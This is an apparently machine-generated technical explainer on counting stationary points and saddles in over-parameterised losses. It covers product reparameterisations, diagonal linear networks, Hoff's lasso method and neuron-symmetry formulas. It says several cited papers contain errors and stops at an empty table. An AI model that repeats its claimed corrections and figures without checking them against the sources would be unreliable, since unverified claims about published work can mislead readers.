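# Exponentially many stationary points in over-parameterised losses, and which of them gradient descent reaches

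## Stationary points and what a change of variables does to them

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix what the model computes, until its outputs match a set of examples. A loss function assigns each parameter setting a number that measures the mismatch, so lower is better. Most training methods are variants of gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps on the loss and can stop only at stationary points, where the slope is zero in every direction. A model with more parameters than its task needs has a great many stationary points, and their number often grows exponentially with the model's size. Only some of them fit the data perfectly. Four questions about them are easily confused: how many there are, whether training can stop at them, which perfect fit it reaches when there are several, and whether that fit is the right one.

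The loss L(θ) is a function of the list of parameters θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the steps approach a continuous path called gradient flow, the solution of dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists like gradient flow because calculus applies to it directly. A stationary point, also called a critical point, is a setting of the parameters where every slope is zero. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends there.

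The gradient is zero at every stationary point, so distinguishing minima from saddles requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At a local minimum, no nearby point has lower loss and no eigenvalue is negative. At a global minimum, no point anywhere has lower loss. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious. A saddle is a stationary point where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A stationary point is a strict saddle if at least one eigenvalue is negative, which means the loss curves downwards in some direction. The textbook *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) uses the example x² − y², where a slight push along y from the origin sends gradient descent downhill. The function x² − y⁴ also has a saddle at the origin, but it is not strict because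 the curvature along y is zero there. Gradient descent almost never ends at a strict saddle, for reasons given in a later section.

### The chain rule

Suppose the predictions depend on a list of coefficients β, with loss ℓ(β). A reparameterisation writes β = φ(θ) and trains θ instead, so the loss becomes L(θ) = ℓ(φ(θ)). Let J be the Jacobian of φ, the table whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of βᵢ with respect to θⱼ. The chain rule gives

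∇L(θ) = Jᵀ ∇ℓ(β), with β = φ(θ).

The right-hand side can vanish for two reasons, and each multiplies stationary points in its own way.

One possibility is that ∇ℓ(β) is already zero. Then every θ that φ maps to β is also stationary. These θ form the fibre over β, so a many-to-one φ can turn one stationary point into many. For example, ℓ(β) = ½(β − 1)² has a single stationary point at β = 1. Writing β = a + b turns that point into the line a + b = 1 and creates no other stationary points, because the Jacobian (1, 1) never vanishes. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024) prove in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes* that global minima, local minima and stationary points all carry over to the fibre in this way under any smooth change of variables.

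The other possibility is that ∇ℓ(β) is not zero but Jᵀ sends it to zero. This requires J to lose rank, meaning that small movements of θ no longer reach every direction in β. For example, the change β = θ³ is one-to-one, so it duplicates no stationary points, but it adds one. The new loss ½(θ³ − 1)² has slope 3θ²(θ³ − 1), which is zero at θ = 1, where the original loss has its minimum, and also at θ = 0, where β = 0 and the original loss has slope −1.

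*Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) calls stationary points inherited from the loss on functions "pure" and those created by the parameterisation "spurious". If a point is pure, all weight settings that compute the same function (its fibre) are also stationary. The fibre of a spurious point may include settings with a non-zero gradient, so whether training can stop at a function can depend on which weights represent it.

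If J has full rank (as many independent rows as there are coefficients), then Jᵀ∇ℓ = 0 forces ∇ℓ = 0. All the created points therefore lie where J loses rank, and that set depends only on φ, not on the data or the loss. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test for networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations. If ℓ is convex (bowl-shaped, with no stationary points except global minima) and the network is wide enough for its functions to fill out the full dimension of their space, then any stationary point with a full-rank Jacobian is a global minimum. Any bad minima must therefore lie where the Jacobian loses rank, and the paper shows that they can exist in very wide networks.

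### The loss ½(uv − 1)² in full

The smallest example with both effects writes one coefficient as a product of two weights, β = uv, and keeps ℓ(β) = ½(β − 1)². The gradient of L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)² has components

∂L/∂u = (uv − 1)v and ∂L/∂v = (uv − 1)u.

Both partial derivatives vanish when uv = 1 or u = v = 0. The points with uv = 1 form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every point on the hyperbola has zero loss, but no path of zero loss joins the branches. Trager and colleagues count such disconnected pieces for linear networks in general, and a chain of h single weights has 2^(h−1) of them.

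The Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − 1 off the diagonal. On the hyperbola, its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and u² + v² across it. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore fit equally well, but the curvature across the valley is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. This difference matters once the steps are not tiny. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, use the same identity when u and v are vectors, where the largest curvature at a minimum is again the squared length of the weights.

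At the origin the Hessian's diagonal entries are zero and the other two are −1, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle. The loss there is ½, and it rises along u = −v and falls along u = v. The fibre over β = 0 consists of both axes. Every point on them has loss ½, but only the origin is stationary; at (0, v), for example, the gradient is (−v, 0). Trager and colleagues use this fact to show that the origin is a saddle without computing second derivatives. If the origin were a local minimum, nearby points on the axes would also be local minima, because they have the same loss, and would therefore be stationary, which they are not. The same reasoning rules out a local maximum.

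Under gradient flow, the sum s = u + v obeys ds/dt = (1 − uv)s, so s never changes sign. Trajectories that start with s > 0 converge to the positive branch, and those that start with s < 0 converge to the negative branch. Only trajectories that start on the line u = −v converge to the saddle at the origin, so its basin of attraction has zero area.

Adding a third factor introduces a saddle that is not strict. For ½(uvw − 1)², the points where exactly two weights are zero are strict saddles, by a theorem in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026). At the origin, where all three weights are zero, every second derivative vanishes along with the gradient, so the saddle is not strict. The loss still falls along u = v = w > 0, but only like the cube of the distance from the origin.

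### When a change of variables creates false minima

A false local minimum would be worse than an extra saddle. At such a point, L has a local minimum at θ, but the original loss ℓ still takes lower values arbitrarily close to β = φ(θ). Levin and colleagues show that this can happen exactly when φ is not open at θ. Open here means that the image of every small neighbourhood of θ contains a full neighbourhood of β within the set of coefficients that φ can reach. If φ is open at θ, then for every continuous ℓ a local minimum of L at θ lies over a local minimum of ℓ, because the points near θ cover everything near β. It is harder to prove the converse, that wherever φ is not open, some smooth ℓ produces a false minimum.

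The map (u, v) ↦ uv is open everywhere. Away from the origin, this follows because its Jacobian has full rank. At the origin, the points (t, t) and (t, −t) give β = t² and β = −t², so even a tiny disc covers both sides of zero. Levin and colleagues also show that applying open maps side by side, each to its own variables, gives another open map. The product parameterisation β = u∘v, in which each coefficient is the product of its own two weights, therefore creates no false minima for any loss. It does create exponentially many saddles, as the next section shows.

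A separate theorem in the same paper shows that a map φ adds no stationary point at θ, for any ℓ, exactly when J can produce every direction in which β can move within the reachable set. This condition is demanding, and it fails for uv at the origin, where J produces no direction.

The paper's example of a false minimum uses the nodal cubic, the plane curve x₂² = x₁²(x₁ + 1), which makes a loop and crosses itself at the origin. The smooth parameterisation x₁ = t² − 1, x₂ = t(t² − 1) passes through the crossing twice, at t = −1 and t = 1. Let the loss be −x₁ − x₂. In terms of t this is (1 − t)(1 + t)², which is zero at t = −1 and positive on both sides of it, so t = −1 is a local minimum. (The paper gives this value of t as +1, which is a sign error.) The crossing is not a local minimum on the curve itself, because the loss decreases in one direction along the other strand. Values of t near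 −1 cover only one strand of the crossing, so the map from t to the curve is not open there.

The example matters because neural networks fail the same test. Levin and colleagues cite a proof that the map from weights to functions is not open for the usual activation functions. They conclude that a network can have a local minimum in its weights that is not a local minimum among the functions it can compute. Small changes to a different weight setting for the same function might then lower the loss. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. It guarantees only that some loss produces such a minimum, and squared error on a given data set may not be one of those losses.

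### Two senses of "over-parameterised", and fitting versus recovering

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) lists three common definitions of over-parameterisation and notes that no formal definition is universally accepted. All three compare the model with the data. Under the simplest, a model is over-parameterised if it has many more adjustable parameters than training examples. Under another, it is over-parameterised if it can fit any labels on far more points than the training set contains.

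Other work compares the model with its target. In a teacher–student experiment, one network (the teacher) generates the data and another (the student) learns from them. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) defines the overparameterisation ratio as the student's number of neurons divided by the teacher's. A student with twice as many neurons as its teacher is over-parameterised in this sense, even if it has far fewer weights than training examples.

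Parameter counts can also be misleading. The loss ½(uv − 1)² has two weights and one equation to satisfy, but the data still determine the model, because every point on the hyperbola uv = 1 gives β = 1 and computes the same function. In other problems the exact fits, the parameter settings with zero training loss, compute different functions, so it matters which one training returns. Recovering the target means ending at the coefficients or function that generated the data, and a perfect fit does not guarantee it.

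Because of noise alone, a model can fit its training data exactly and still estimate the underlying coefficients badly. *Large deviations for linear regressions* (2026) finds that in ordinary least squares, the error in the underlying coefficients diverges at the threshold where the training loss reaches zero. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) gives the elementary reason that an exact fit to data with measurement error may reproduce that error. For networks with quadratic activations, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) derives separate thresholds in the number of observations for interpolation and for perfect recovery. The recovery threshold is lower for almost all network sizes.

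Even without noise, models that fit the training data exactly can give different predictions on a new input. Suppose a model predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with output 2. The exact fits form the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The points (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8) all lie on this line, but on the new input (1, 0) they predict 2, 0 and 0.4. All three have the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

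Extra knowledge about the target can narrow the choice. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, treat the case where the target is sparse, with at most s non-zero coefficients, and recall that identifying every such target takes at least 2s measurements. Here s = 1 but there is only one measurement, and two sparse solutions fit it, (2, 0) and (0, 1). Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares gives (0.4, 0.8), which is neither of them. Choosing the one with the smallest |β₁| + |β₂| gives (0, 1), which is the target if (0, 1) generated the data but not if (2, 0) did. The training loss is zero in both cases.

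## Counting stationary points when each coefficient is a product

The loss ½(uv − 1)² has one saddle and two separate branches of exact fits. A model with many coefficients faces a similar choice for each of them, and the choices multiply. The easiest case to count is one where the coefficients don't interact. Let each coefficient be the square of one weight, βⱼ = uⱼ², and let the loss be

L(u) = Σⱼ ¼(uⱼ² − bⱼ)²,

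where j runs from 1 to p and every target bⱼ is positive. The slope along uⱼ is uⱼ(uⱼ² − bⱼ). It involves no other weight, and it vanishes at 0, √bⱼ and −√bⱼ. (If bⱼ were negative, only 0 would remain.) A stationary point can take any of the three values in each coordinate, so there are 3^p stationary points.

The 2^p stationary points with no zeros are exact fits. They all give the same coefficients, β = b, because squaring removes the signs. With p = 20, there are 3,486,784,401 stationary points, of which 1,048,576, or about one in 3,325, are exact fits.

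The other stationary points can be classified by how many of their coordinates are zero. The curvature along uⱼ is 3uⱼ² − bⱼ, which equals 2bⱼ at ±√bⱼ and −bⱼ at zero, so at a point with k zeros the loss curves downwards along exactly k coordinates. The loss at that point is the sum of ¼bⱼ² over the coordinates at zero. There are C(p, k) · 2^(p−k) points with k zeros, where C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of p. The point with all weights at zero is a local maximum, and every point with between 1 and p − 1 zeros is a strict saddle. For p = 20, the most common numbers of zeros are six and seven, with 635,043,840 points each.

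Under gradient flow, each weight that starts nonzero converges to whichever of √bⱼ and −√bⱼ has the same sign. Training therefore reaches an exact fit from every start without a zero weight, regardless of how many of the stationary points are saddles.

### Linear regression with two weights per coefficient

Writing each coefficient as a product of two separate weights, rather than as a square, allows it to be negative. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study linear regression with β = u∘v. The model is called a diagonal linear network because it can be read as a small neural network that multiplies each input by its own weight vⱼ, then by uⱼ, and adds up the results.

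Let the training set have n examples. The n × p matrix X holds the inputs, one example per row, and the vector y holds the n outputs. The loss on the coefficients is L(β) = ‖Xβ − y‖²/(2n), which is convex. Its gradient is

g = Xᵀ(Xβ − y)/n.

The entry gⱼ is zero when changing βⱼ alone would not improve the loss to first order. By the chain rule, the slope of the new loss along uⱼ is vⱼgⱼ and the slope along vⱼ is uⱼgⱼ. A weight setting is therefore stationary exactly when, for every j, either gⱼ = 0 or uⱼ = vⱼ = 0.

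If every gⱼ is zero, then β minimises the convex loss L and the point is a global minimum. Otherwise, some coordinate has gⱼ ≠ 0 and both of its weights equal to zero. The Hessian's two-by-two block for those weights has zeros on the diagonal and gⱼ off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are gⱼ and −gⱼ. The point is a strict saddle, like the origin of ½(uv − 1)². This proves a lemma in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhao, Yang and He, 2019) that the loss has no local maxima, all its local minima are global, and all its saddles are strict. The local maximum of the squared version disappears because, with two separate weights, the loss rises from the origin in one direction and falls in another.

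Pesme and Flammarion's Proposition 1 describes the coefficients at these saddles. The support of β is the set of coordinates where βⱼ is not zero. At a stationary point, gⱼ must be zero everywhere on the support, since neither weight is zero there. This is the condition for β to minimise L among all coefficient vectors that are zero outside the support. (The proof in the paper's appendix mistakenly states this condition for coordinates outside the support instead of inside it.) So every saddle is the best fit for a model restricted to some subset of the inputs, and for the saddle at the origin that subset is empty.

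The paper has an example with two coefficients and two training examples, in which the data come from β = (−0.2, 2). There are three saddles:

- (0, 0), with loss 0.07;
- (0.2, 0), the best fit using only the first input, with loss 0.06;
- (0, 1.6), the best fit using only the second input, with loss 0.006.

The paper prints the last entry of XᵀX as −0.2, but the diagonal entries of such a matrix can't be negative. The losses here use 0.1, which gives the stated saddles. The saddle at (0.2, 0) has the wrong sign in its first coefficient. The two inputs are correlated, so when the model can use only the first, that input's coefficient also has to account for the effect of the second. In general, setting some of the target's coefficients to zero does not give a saddle.

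### How many saddles there are

Proposition 1 reduces counting saddles to counting supports. There are 2^p subsets of p coordinates, so there are at most 2^p saddles if each subset has a single best fit. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues considered each non-empty set A of coordinates, setting both weights to zero inside A and requiring gⱼ = 0 outside it. Since there are 2^p − 1 such sets, they concluded that there could be "at least 2^p − 1" saddle points.

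The recipe does produce a stationary point for every A, but the point need not be a saddle. The earlier example with one training example, input (1, 2) and output 2, shows what goes wrong. The recipe gives three points:

- with A = {1, 2}, β = (0, 0);
- with A = {1}, β = (0, 1);
- with A = {2}, β = (2, 0).

The last two are the sparse exact fits described earlier, so they are global minima. The origin is the only saddle, whereas the formula gives three.

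The same thing happens whenever p exceeds n and the data are generic, meaning that they satisfy no special coincidences. Inputs and outputs drawn from a continuous distribution are generic with probability one. Any n columns of X are then linearly independent, so they span n-dimensional space and some combination of them reproduces y exactly. A model that can use n or more inputs therefore fits the data perfectly, and the recipe yields a minimum. With fewer than n inputs, a perfect fit is impossible, and the best fit on each support is unique, uses every input in the support and leaves gⱼ ≠ 0 for every input outside it. Distinct supports of this size therefore give distinct saddles. Pesme and Flammarion's appendix allows a saddle to have up to n non-zero coefficients, but for generic data the limit is n − 1.

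The corrected number of saddle coefficient vectors for p > n is

C(p, 0) + C(p, 1) + … + C(p, n − 1).

For p = 20 and n = 5 this is 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196. The uncorrected formula gives 1,048,575, and more than 99 per cent of the points it counts are exact fits. Pesme and Flammarion use almost the same sum to bound the number of steps in an algorithm that follows training from saddle to saddle. Their sum also includes the term for k = n, which allows for a final exact fit with n non-zero coefficients.

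When n is at least p and the data are generic, only the full support achieves the best fit, so the count of 2^p − 1 saddles is exact. The two-coefficient example has n = p = 2 and three saddles, which matches this count.

Whether the number is "exponential" therefore depends on how much data there is. With n fixed at 5, the count grows only like the fourth power of p. At p = 1,000 it is about 42 billion, while 2^1000 has 302 digits. If n grows in proportion to p, the count grows exponentially. Zhao, Yang and He (2022) kept the phrase "exponentially many" but dropped the figure when they published the revised paper in *Biometrika* as *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization*.

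The count changes again when the target is sparse and there is no noise, the case that most interests people who use the parameterisation. Suppose y = Xβ* exactly, where β* has s non-zero coefficients. These outputs are not generic, because any support that contains all s of the true coordinates fits the data perfectly, even if it is smaller than n. With p = 20, n = 5 and s = 2, there are 1 + 18 + 153 = 172 supports of at most four coordinates that contain both true ones, so the number of saddles falls from 6,196 to 6,024. For n ≥ p and otherwise generic inputs, the count is 2^p − 2^(p−s), or 786,432 for the same p and s, rather than 2^p − 1.

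For generic data, a saddle with k non-zero coefficients also has exactly p − k downward-curving directions along which training can escape, one for each coordinate whose two weights are both zero. With p = 20 and n = 5, no saddle has more than four non-zero coefficients, so each has at least 16 such directions. Training can still stop at a saddle because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, gradient descent never moves a coordinate's two weights if both start at exactly zero. But they also prove that a random start with a small enough step size leads to a global minimum with probability one. A later section examines results of this kind.

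### What is being counted

The 6,196 saddles are coefficient vectors, and most of them correspond to infinitely many weight settings. In *Smoothing the Edges*, Kolb, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe the fibre over β, the set of weights whose product is β, one coordinate at a time. As in the one-coefficient example, the pairs (uⱼ, vⱼ) form a hyperbola with two branches if βⱼ ≠ 0, and the two axes, which are connected, if βⱼ = 0. If β has s non-zero entries, its fibre has 2^s connected pieces, one for each choice of branches, so the fibre over (3, −2, 0) has four. Moving between pieces with β fixed would require some uⱼ to change sign, but uⱼ can't pass through zero while uⱼvⱼ stays at a non-zero βⱼ.

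The whole fibre is stationary at an exact fit, since g = 0. Only part of it is stationary at a saddle, because where gⱼ ≠ 0 the two factors must lie at the point where the axes cross. Restricting to this part doesn't change the number of pieces. The stationary points over a saddle with k non-zero coefficients form 2^k pieces, each a k-dimensional surface.

One can therefore count coefficient vectors or connected pieces, but counting individual weight settings is pointless because there are usually infinitely many. As a statement about weight settings, "at least 2^p − 1 saddle points" is true for generic data whenever n and p are both at least 2, because a single saddle with one non-zero coefficient gives a curve of them. The claim is informative only as a count of something finite, and it fails only under that reading.

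For p = 20 and generic data the two finite counts are as follows.

| Training examples n | Saddle coefficient vectors | Connected pieces of saddles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 5 | 6,196 | 87,441 |
| 10 | 431,910 | 131,230,609 |
| 15 | 1,026,876 | 2,450,463,633 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,575 | 3,485,735,825 |

In the last row the data determine a single best β with no zero entries, and its fibre has 2^20 pieces. Adding these minima to the saddles gives 3^20 pieces of stationary points, the same total as for the separable loss at the start of the section. The regression's stationary points form surfaces rather than isolated points, but each coordinate has the same three options, with uⱼ positive, negative or zero.

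When p exceeds n, each exact β with s non-zero entries still has 2^s pieces in its own fibre, but there is now a continuum of exact βs, and moving among them joins the pieces. In the example β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, start from an exact fit with u₁ > 0 and move along the line to β = (0, 1), adjusting only v₁ and v₂. Now v₁ = 0, so u₁ can pass through zero and become negative without changing the predictions. The same works for u₂ at β = (2, 0). For generic data with p > n, every coefficient is zero at some exact fit, so every sign can be flipped in this way. Having too few examples to determine β therefore joins all the exact fits into one connected set in weight space, as well as removing saddles.

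The same problem of definition arises for linear networks with full weight matrices. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) notes that each stationary product of the weight matrices corresponds to infinitely many stationary weight settings. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) gets a finite count by treating settings as the same if an invertible linear change of the hidden layer turns one into the other. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually through a narrower hidden layer. Counted this way, a linear autoencoder with n inputs and h hidden units has C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, h) stationary points. The sum has the same form as the one for regression, but it stops at the number of hidden units rather than the number of training examples.

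Using more than two weights per coefficient, as in the deeper products that *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* studies, changes the number of pieces per saddle but not the number of saddle coefficient vectors. With m weights per coefficient, the slope along any one weight is gⱼ times the product of the others. All m slopes are zero if gⱼ = 0 or if at least two of the weights are zero, and in the latter case βⱼ = 0. The saddle coefficient vectors are still the best fits on restricted supports. But each non-zero coefficient now has 2^(m−1) sign patterns, so a saddle with k non-zero coefficients has 2^((m−1)k) pieces.

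### Hoff's penalty and an early experiment

The product parameterisation entered this literature as a way to compute a standard statistical estimator. The lasso fits a linear regression while adding a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so plain calculus doesn't apply there, and lasso software uses specialised algorithms. Hoff (2017), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, replaces β by u∘v and penalises the squares of the weights instead:

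‖X(u∘v) − y‖² + (λ/2) Σⱼ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²).

This function is smooth everywhere. It is equivalent to the lasso because (uⱼ² + vⱼ²)/2 is never less than |uⱼvⱼ|, with equality exactly when |uⱼ| = |vⱼ|. The smallest penalty among all pairs of weights with product βⱼ is therefore λ|βⱼ|, the lasso penalty. Hoff proves that the two problems have the same minimum value and that every local minimum of the smooth one gives a minimum of the lasso. The proof of the second claim uses the openness of the product map, the property that rules out false minima.

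The penalty also makes the stationary points easier to count, because it selects points from the continuous families. Setting the slopes to zero gives uⱼ² = vⱼ² at every stationary point. A positive coefficient then allows only the weights (√βⱼ, √βⱼ) and (−√βⱼ, −√βⱼ), a negative one allows only (√|βⱼ|, −√|βⱼ|) and (−√|βⱼ|, √|βⱼ|), and a zero coefficient allows only (0, 0). Each lasso solution with s non-zero coefficients therefore has exactly 2^s equivalent minimisers, as Kolb and colleagues state, in place of the 2^s surfaces of the unpenalised loss.

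Kolb and colleagues illustrate this with the one-coefficient loss (1 − 1.5β)² + 2|β|, whose minimum is at β = 2/9. The smooth version (1 − 1.5uv)² + u² + v² has three stationary points, which are minima at u = v ≈ ±0.47 and a strict saddle at the origin with Hessian eigenvalues −1 and 5. The origin isn't always a saddle. For a coefficient at zero, the relevant eigenvalues are λ plus and minus the slope of the data-fit term along that coefficient. If the slope is smaller in magnitude than λ, both eigenvalues are positive and there is no downward direction. The lasso keeps a coefficient at zero under the same condition.

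So an algorithm for the smooth problem could in principle stop at a saddle that is not a lasso solution. Hoff gives the origin as an example, but reports that this didn't happen in any numerical case he tried. His algorithm alternates between the two sets of weights, u and v. With v fixed, the objective is quadratic in u, so solving one linear system gives the best u. The algorithm then fixes u, solves for v, and repeats. Each step is a ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

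Hoff tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with n = 150 examples and p = 100 coefficients. Each true coefficient was equally likely to be zero or drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation ½. He compared the method with two established algorithms that work on β directly: local quadratic approximation, which also solves a series of ridge regressions, and cyclic coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time. All three started from the ordinary least-squares estimate. At convergence, the relative differences between their objective values were below 0.001 per cent on every dataset, and their estimation errors agreed to three decimal places.

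The median number of iterations was 16 for the product method, 34 for local quadratic approximation and 29 for coordinate descent. Each iteration of the product method requires two ridge regressions, while local quadratic approximation requires one, so the product method was only slightly faster overall, taking 0.96 seconds for all 100 datasets compared with 1.10. Coordinate descent took 3.40 seconds, but Hoff notes that its loops are especially slow in R and that compiled code would probably narrow the gap.

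The agreement in objective values matters more here than the speed, because the lasso is convex and an algorithm stuck at a saddle would have shown a visibly worse value than the other two. Without the penalty, a generic problem of this size has 2^100 − 1 saddle coefficient vectors, about 1.3 × 10^30. Zhao and colleagues cite these results as encouraging performance despite exponentially many stationary points, and they were an early sign that the saddles do little harm. But the test was mild, because there were more examples than coefficients, the starting point was already a reasonable fit with no coefficient at zero, and the algorithm solved for half the weights exactly at each step instead of following the gradient.

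Hoff also points out that rounding very small weights to exactly zero, as one might to save computing time when p is large, can trap his algorithm. A single zero weight fixes its coefficient at zero under these updates, because if vⱼ = 0, the next update sets uⱼ = 0, and the one after that leaves vⱼ at zero. He therefore alternates the updates with coordinate descent steps on β, which can make a zero coefficient non-zero again.

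## Counting stationary points in neural networks

A diagonal linear network gives each coefficient its own weights, so its stationary points multiply through the choice of signs and zeros. In an ordinary neural network they multiply because the neurons are interchangeable. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Neuron i takes a weighted sum of the inputs using its incoming weights wᵢ, applies a fixed activation function σ, and multiplies the result by its output weight aᵢ. The network adds up these results, so reordering the neurons does not change its output. If all m neurons differ, each weight setting is one of m! settings that compute the same function. In a network with ten hidden neurons, each minimum with distinct neurons is one of 3,628,800 equivalent minima.

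A less obvious symmetry appears when two neurons have the same incoming weights, because the predictions then depend on their output weights only through the sum. Splitting a neuron with output weight 3 into two copies with output weights 1 and 2, or 5 and −2, does not change the function.

The symmetry also constrains training. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves that under gradient flow, two neurons that start identical stay identical, and two that start different cannot become identical in finite time.

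### Why copied neurons keep the gradient at zero

Let eₖ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction on example k. For squared error this is just the prediction error, up to a constant. Define

V(w) = Σₖ eₖ σ(w·xₖ) and U(w) = Σₖ eₖ σ′(w·xₖ) xₖ.

The slope of the loss along the output weight aᵢ is V(wᵢ), and the slopes along the incoming weights are aᵢU(wᵢ). At a stationary point, all these slopes are zero for every neuron.

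Splitting one neuron, with incoming weights w and output weight a, into two copies that keep w and have output weights ta and (1 − t)a leaves the predictions unchanged, so the eₖ, V and U are unchanged too. The slope along each copy's output weight is V(w), which is zero. The slopes along the incoming weights are taU(w) and (1 − t)aU(w), which are also zero. Every value of t therefore gives a stationary point of the wider network, so one isolated point becomes a line of them. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, credit this result to a 2000 theorem by Fukumizu and Amari. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, add the converse, that a split point is stationary only if the original was.

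By the chain rule, the copied neurons contribute duplicate columns to the Jacobian, so it loses rank. The wider network may be able to reach a lower error, but no small change to its weights reduces the error to first order.

Adding a neuron with output weight zero also widens a network without changing its function. The derivative of the loss with respect to that output weight is V(w′), where w′ is the new neuron's incoming weight vector. V(w′) is nonzero for most w′, so the wider point is usually not stationary. At an exact fit, however, every eₖ is zero, so V is zero everywhere and w′ can be anything. Exact fits can therefore be widened in more ways than other stationary points, and they need a separate formula.

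### The formulas for G and T

Suppose a network with r neurons has a stationary point with r different incoming weight vectors and no zero output weights. To reproduce it with m neurons by copying, each of the m must take one of the r vectors, and each vector must appear at least once. This is the same as colouring m numbered balls with r colours and using every colour. There are r^m colourings in total. Subtracting those that miss a colour, adding back those that miss two, and so on gives

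G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) i^m, with i running from 1 to r.

For two vectors and three neurons, G(2, 3) = 2³ − 2 = 6. With the vectors called A and B, the six assignments are AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA. For three vectors and four neurons, G(3, 4) = 3⁴ − 3·2⁴ + 3 = 36. A direct count gives the same total, since one of the three vectors must appear twice and each choice of that vector allows 4!/2! = 12 arrangements.

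Each assignment leaves m − r free choices in dividing the output weights, so it gives an (m − r)-dimensional flat family of stationary points. Different families do not intersect because their incoming weights differ. Their points are the symmetry-induced stationary points of the wider network.

For exact fits, Şimşek and colleagues assume that r* is the smallest width that reaches zero loss, and that the fit at that width is unique up to reordering. In a wider network some neurons can be silent, either singly or in groups. A silent group shares an arbitrary incoming vector and has output weights that sum to zero. If u neurons are silent, there are C(m, u) ways to choose them, G(r, m − u) ways to assign the rest, and B(u) ways to divide the silent ones into groups. The number of flat pieces of the set of exact fits is therefore

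T(r, m) = Σᵤ C(m, u) G(r, m − u) B(u), with u running from 0 to m − r.

The B(u) are the Bell numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 15, 52 and so on. With one spare neuron, only u = 0 and u = 1 occur:

- T(2, 3) = G(2, 3) + 3·G(2, 2) = 6 + 3·2 = 12
- T(3, 4) = G(3, 4) + 4·G(3, 3) = 36 + 4·6 = 60

With no spare neurons, the formula gives T(r, r) = r! isolated points. Adding one spare neuron connects them all. The spare neuron has zero output weight, so its incoming weights can change to match those of any active neuron without changing the loss. The output weight can then move gradually from the active neuron to its copy, which makes the active neuron the new spare. Repeating this swap produces every reordering of the neurons at zero loss. In a deeper network, one spare neuron in each hidden layer is enough.

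Şimşek and colleagues prove that T counts all the exact fits under two further conditions, that the data cover the whole input space and that the activation function has no symmetry of its own. Tanh doesn't meet the second condition, because reversing the signs of both a neuron's incoming and output weights leaves its contribution unchanged. The sigmoid and softplus functions have related symmetries, so T undercounts the exact fits for all three. A finite training set can also allow exact fits that T leaves out.

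### A few spare neurons, and many

To compare the two kinds of family in a network of width m, let Nₖ be the number of stationary points, up to reordering, in a network with r* − k neurons. As before, we count only points with distinct incoming vectors and no silent neurons. None of them is an exact fit, and each produces G(r* − k, m) families in the wide network.

With a fixed number h of spare neurons and a large r*, Şimşek and colleagues show that

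G(r* − k, m) / T(r*, m) ≈ (r*)^k / [2^k (h + 1)(h + 2)…(h + k)].

For r* = 100 and one spare neuron, the approximation gives 25 families per piece of the set of exact fits when k = 1, and about 417 when k = 2. The exact ratio for k = 1 is 24.1. These figures are for a single narrow stationary point, so they must still be multiplied by Nₖ.

In very wide networks the comparison reverses. If Nₖ ≤ C(r* − 1, k − 1) for every k, the ratio of all the other families to the pieces of exact fits is eventually at most ((r* − 1)/r*)^m. The proof uses the colouring argument again. There are (r* − 1)^m ways to colour m balls with r* − 1 colours, and sorting them by the colours they actually use gives

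Σᵣ C(r* − 1, r) G(r, m) = (r* − 1)^m.

The assumption on Nₖ implies that the total number of other families is at most this sum. T(r*, m) is at least G(r*, m), which approaches (r*)^m as m grows.

The assumption is strong because, for k = 1, it allows only one stationary point, up to reordering, in a network that is one neuron too narrow. Şimşek and colleagues impose it without deriving it. But the reversal requires only that the Nₖ be finite. T grows faster than any exponential because of the Bell numbers, which count the ways to group the silent neurons. Since the Nₖ do not depend on m, the ratio still falls to zero.

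The formulas give the following numbers for r* = 4, with one stationary point at each narrower width.

| Width m | Pieces of exact fits, T(4, m) | Other families | Ratio | (3/4)^m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
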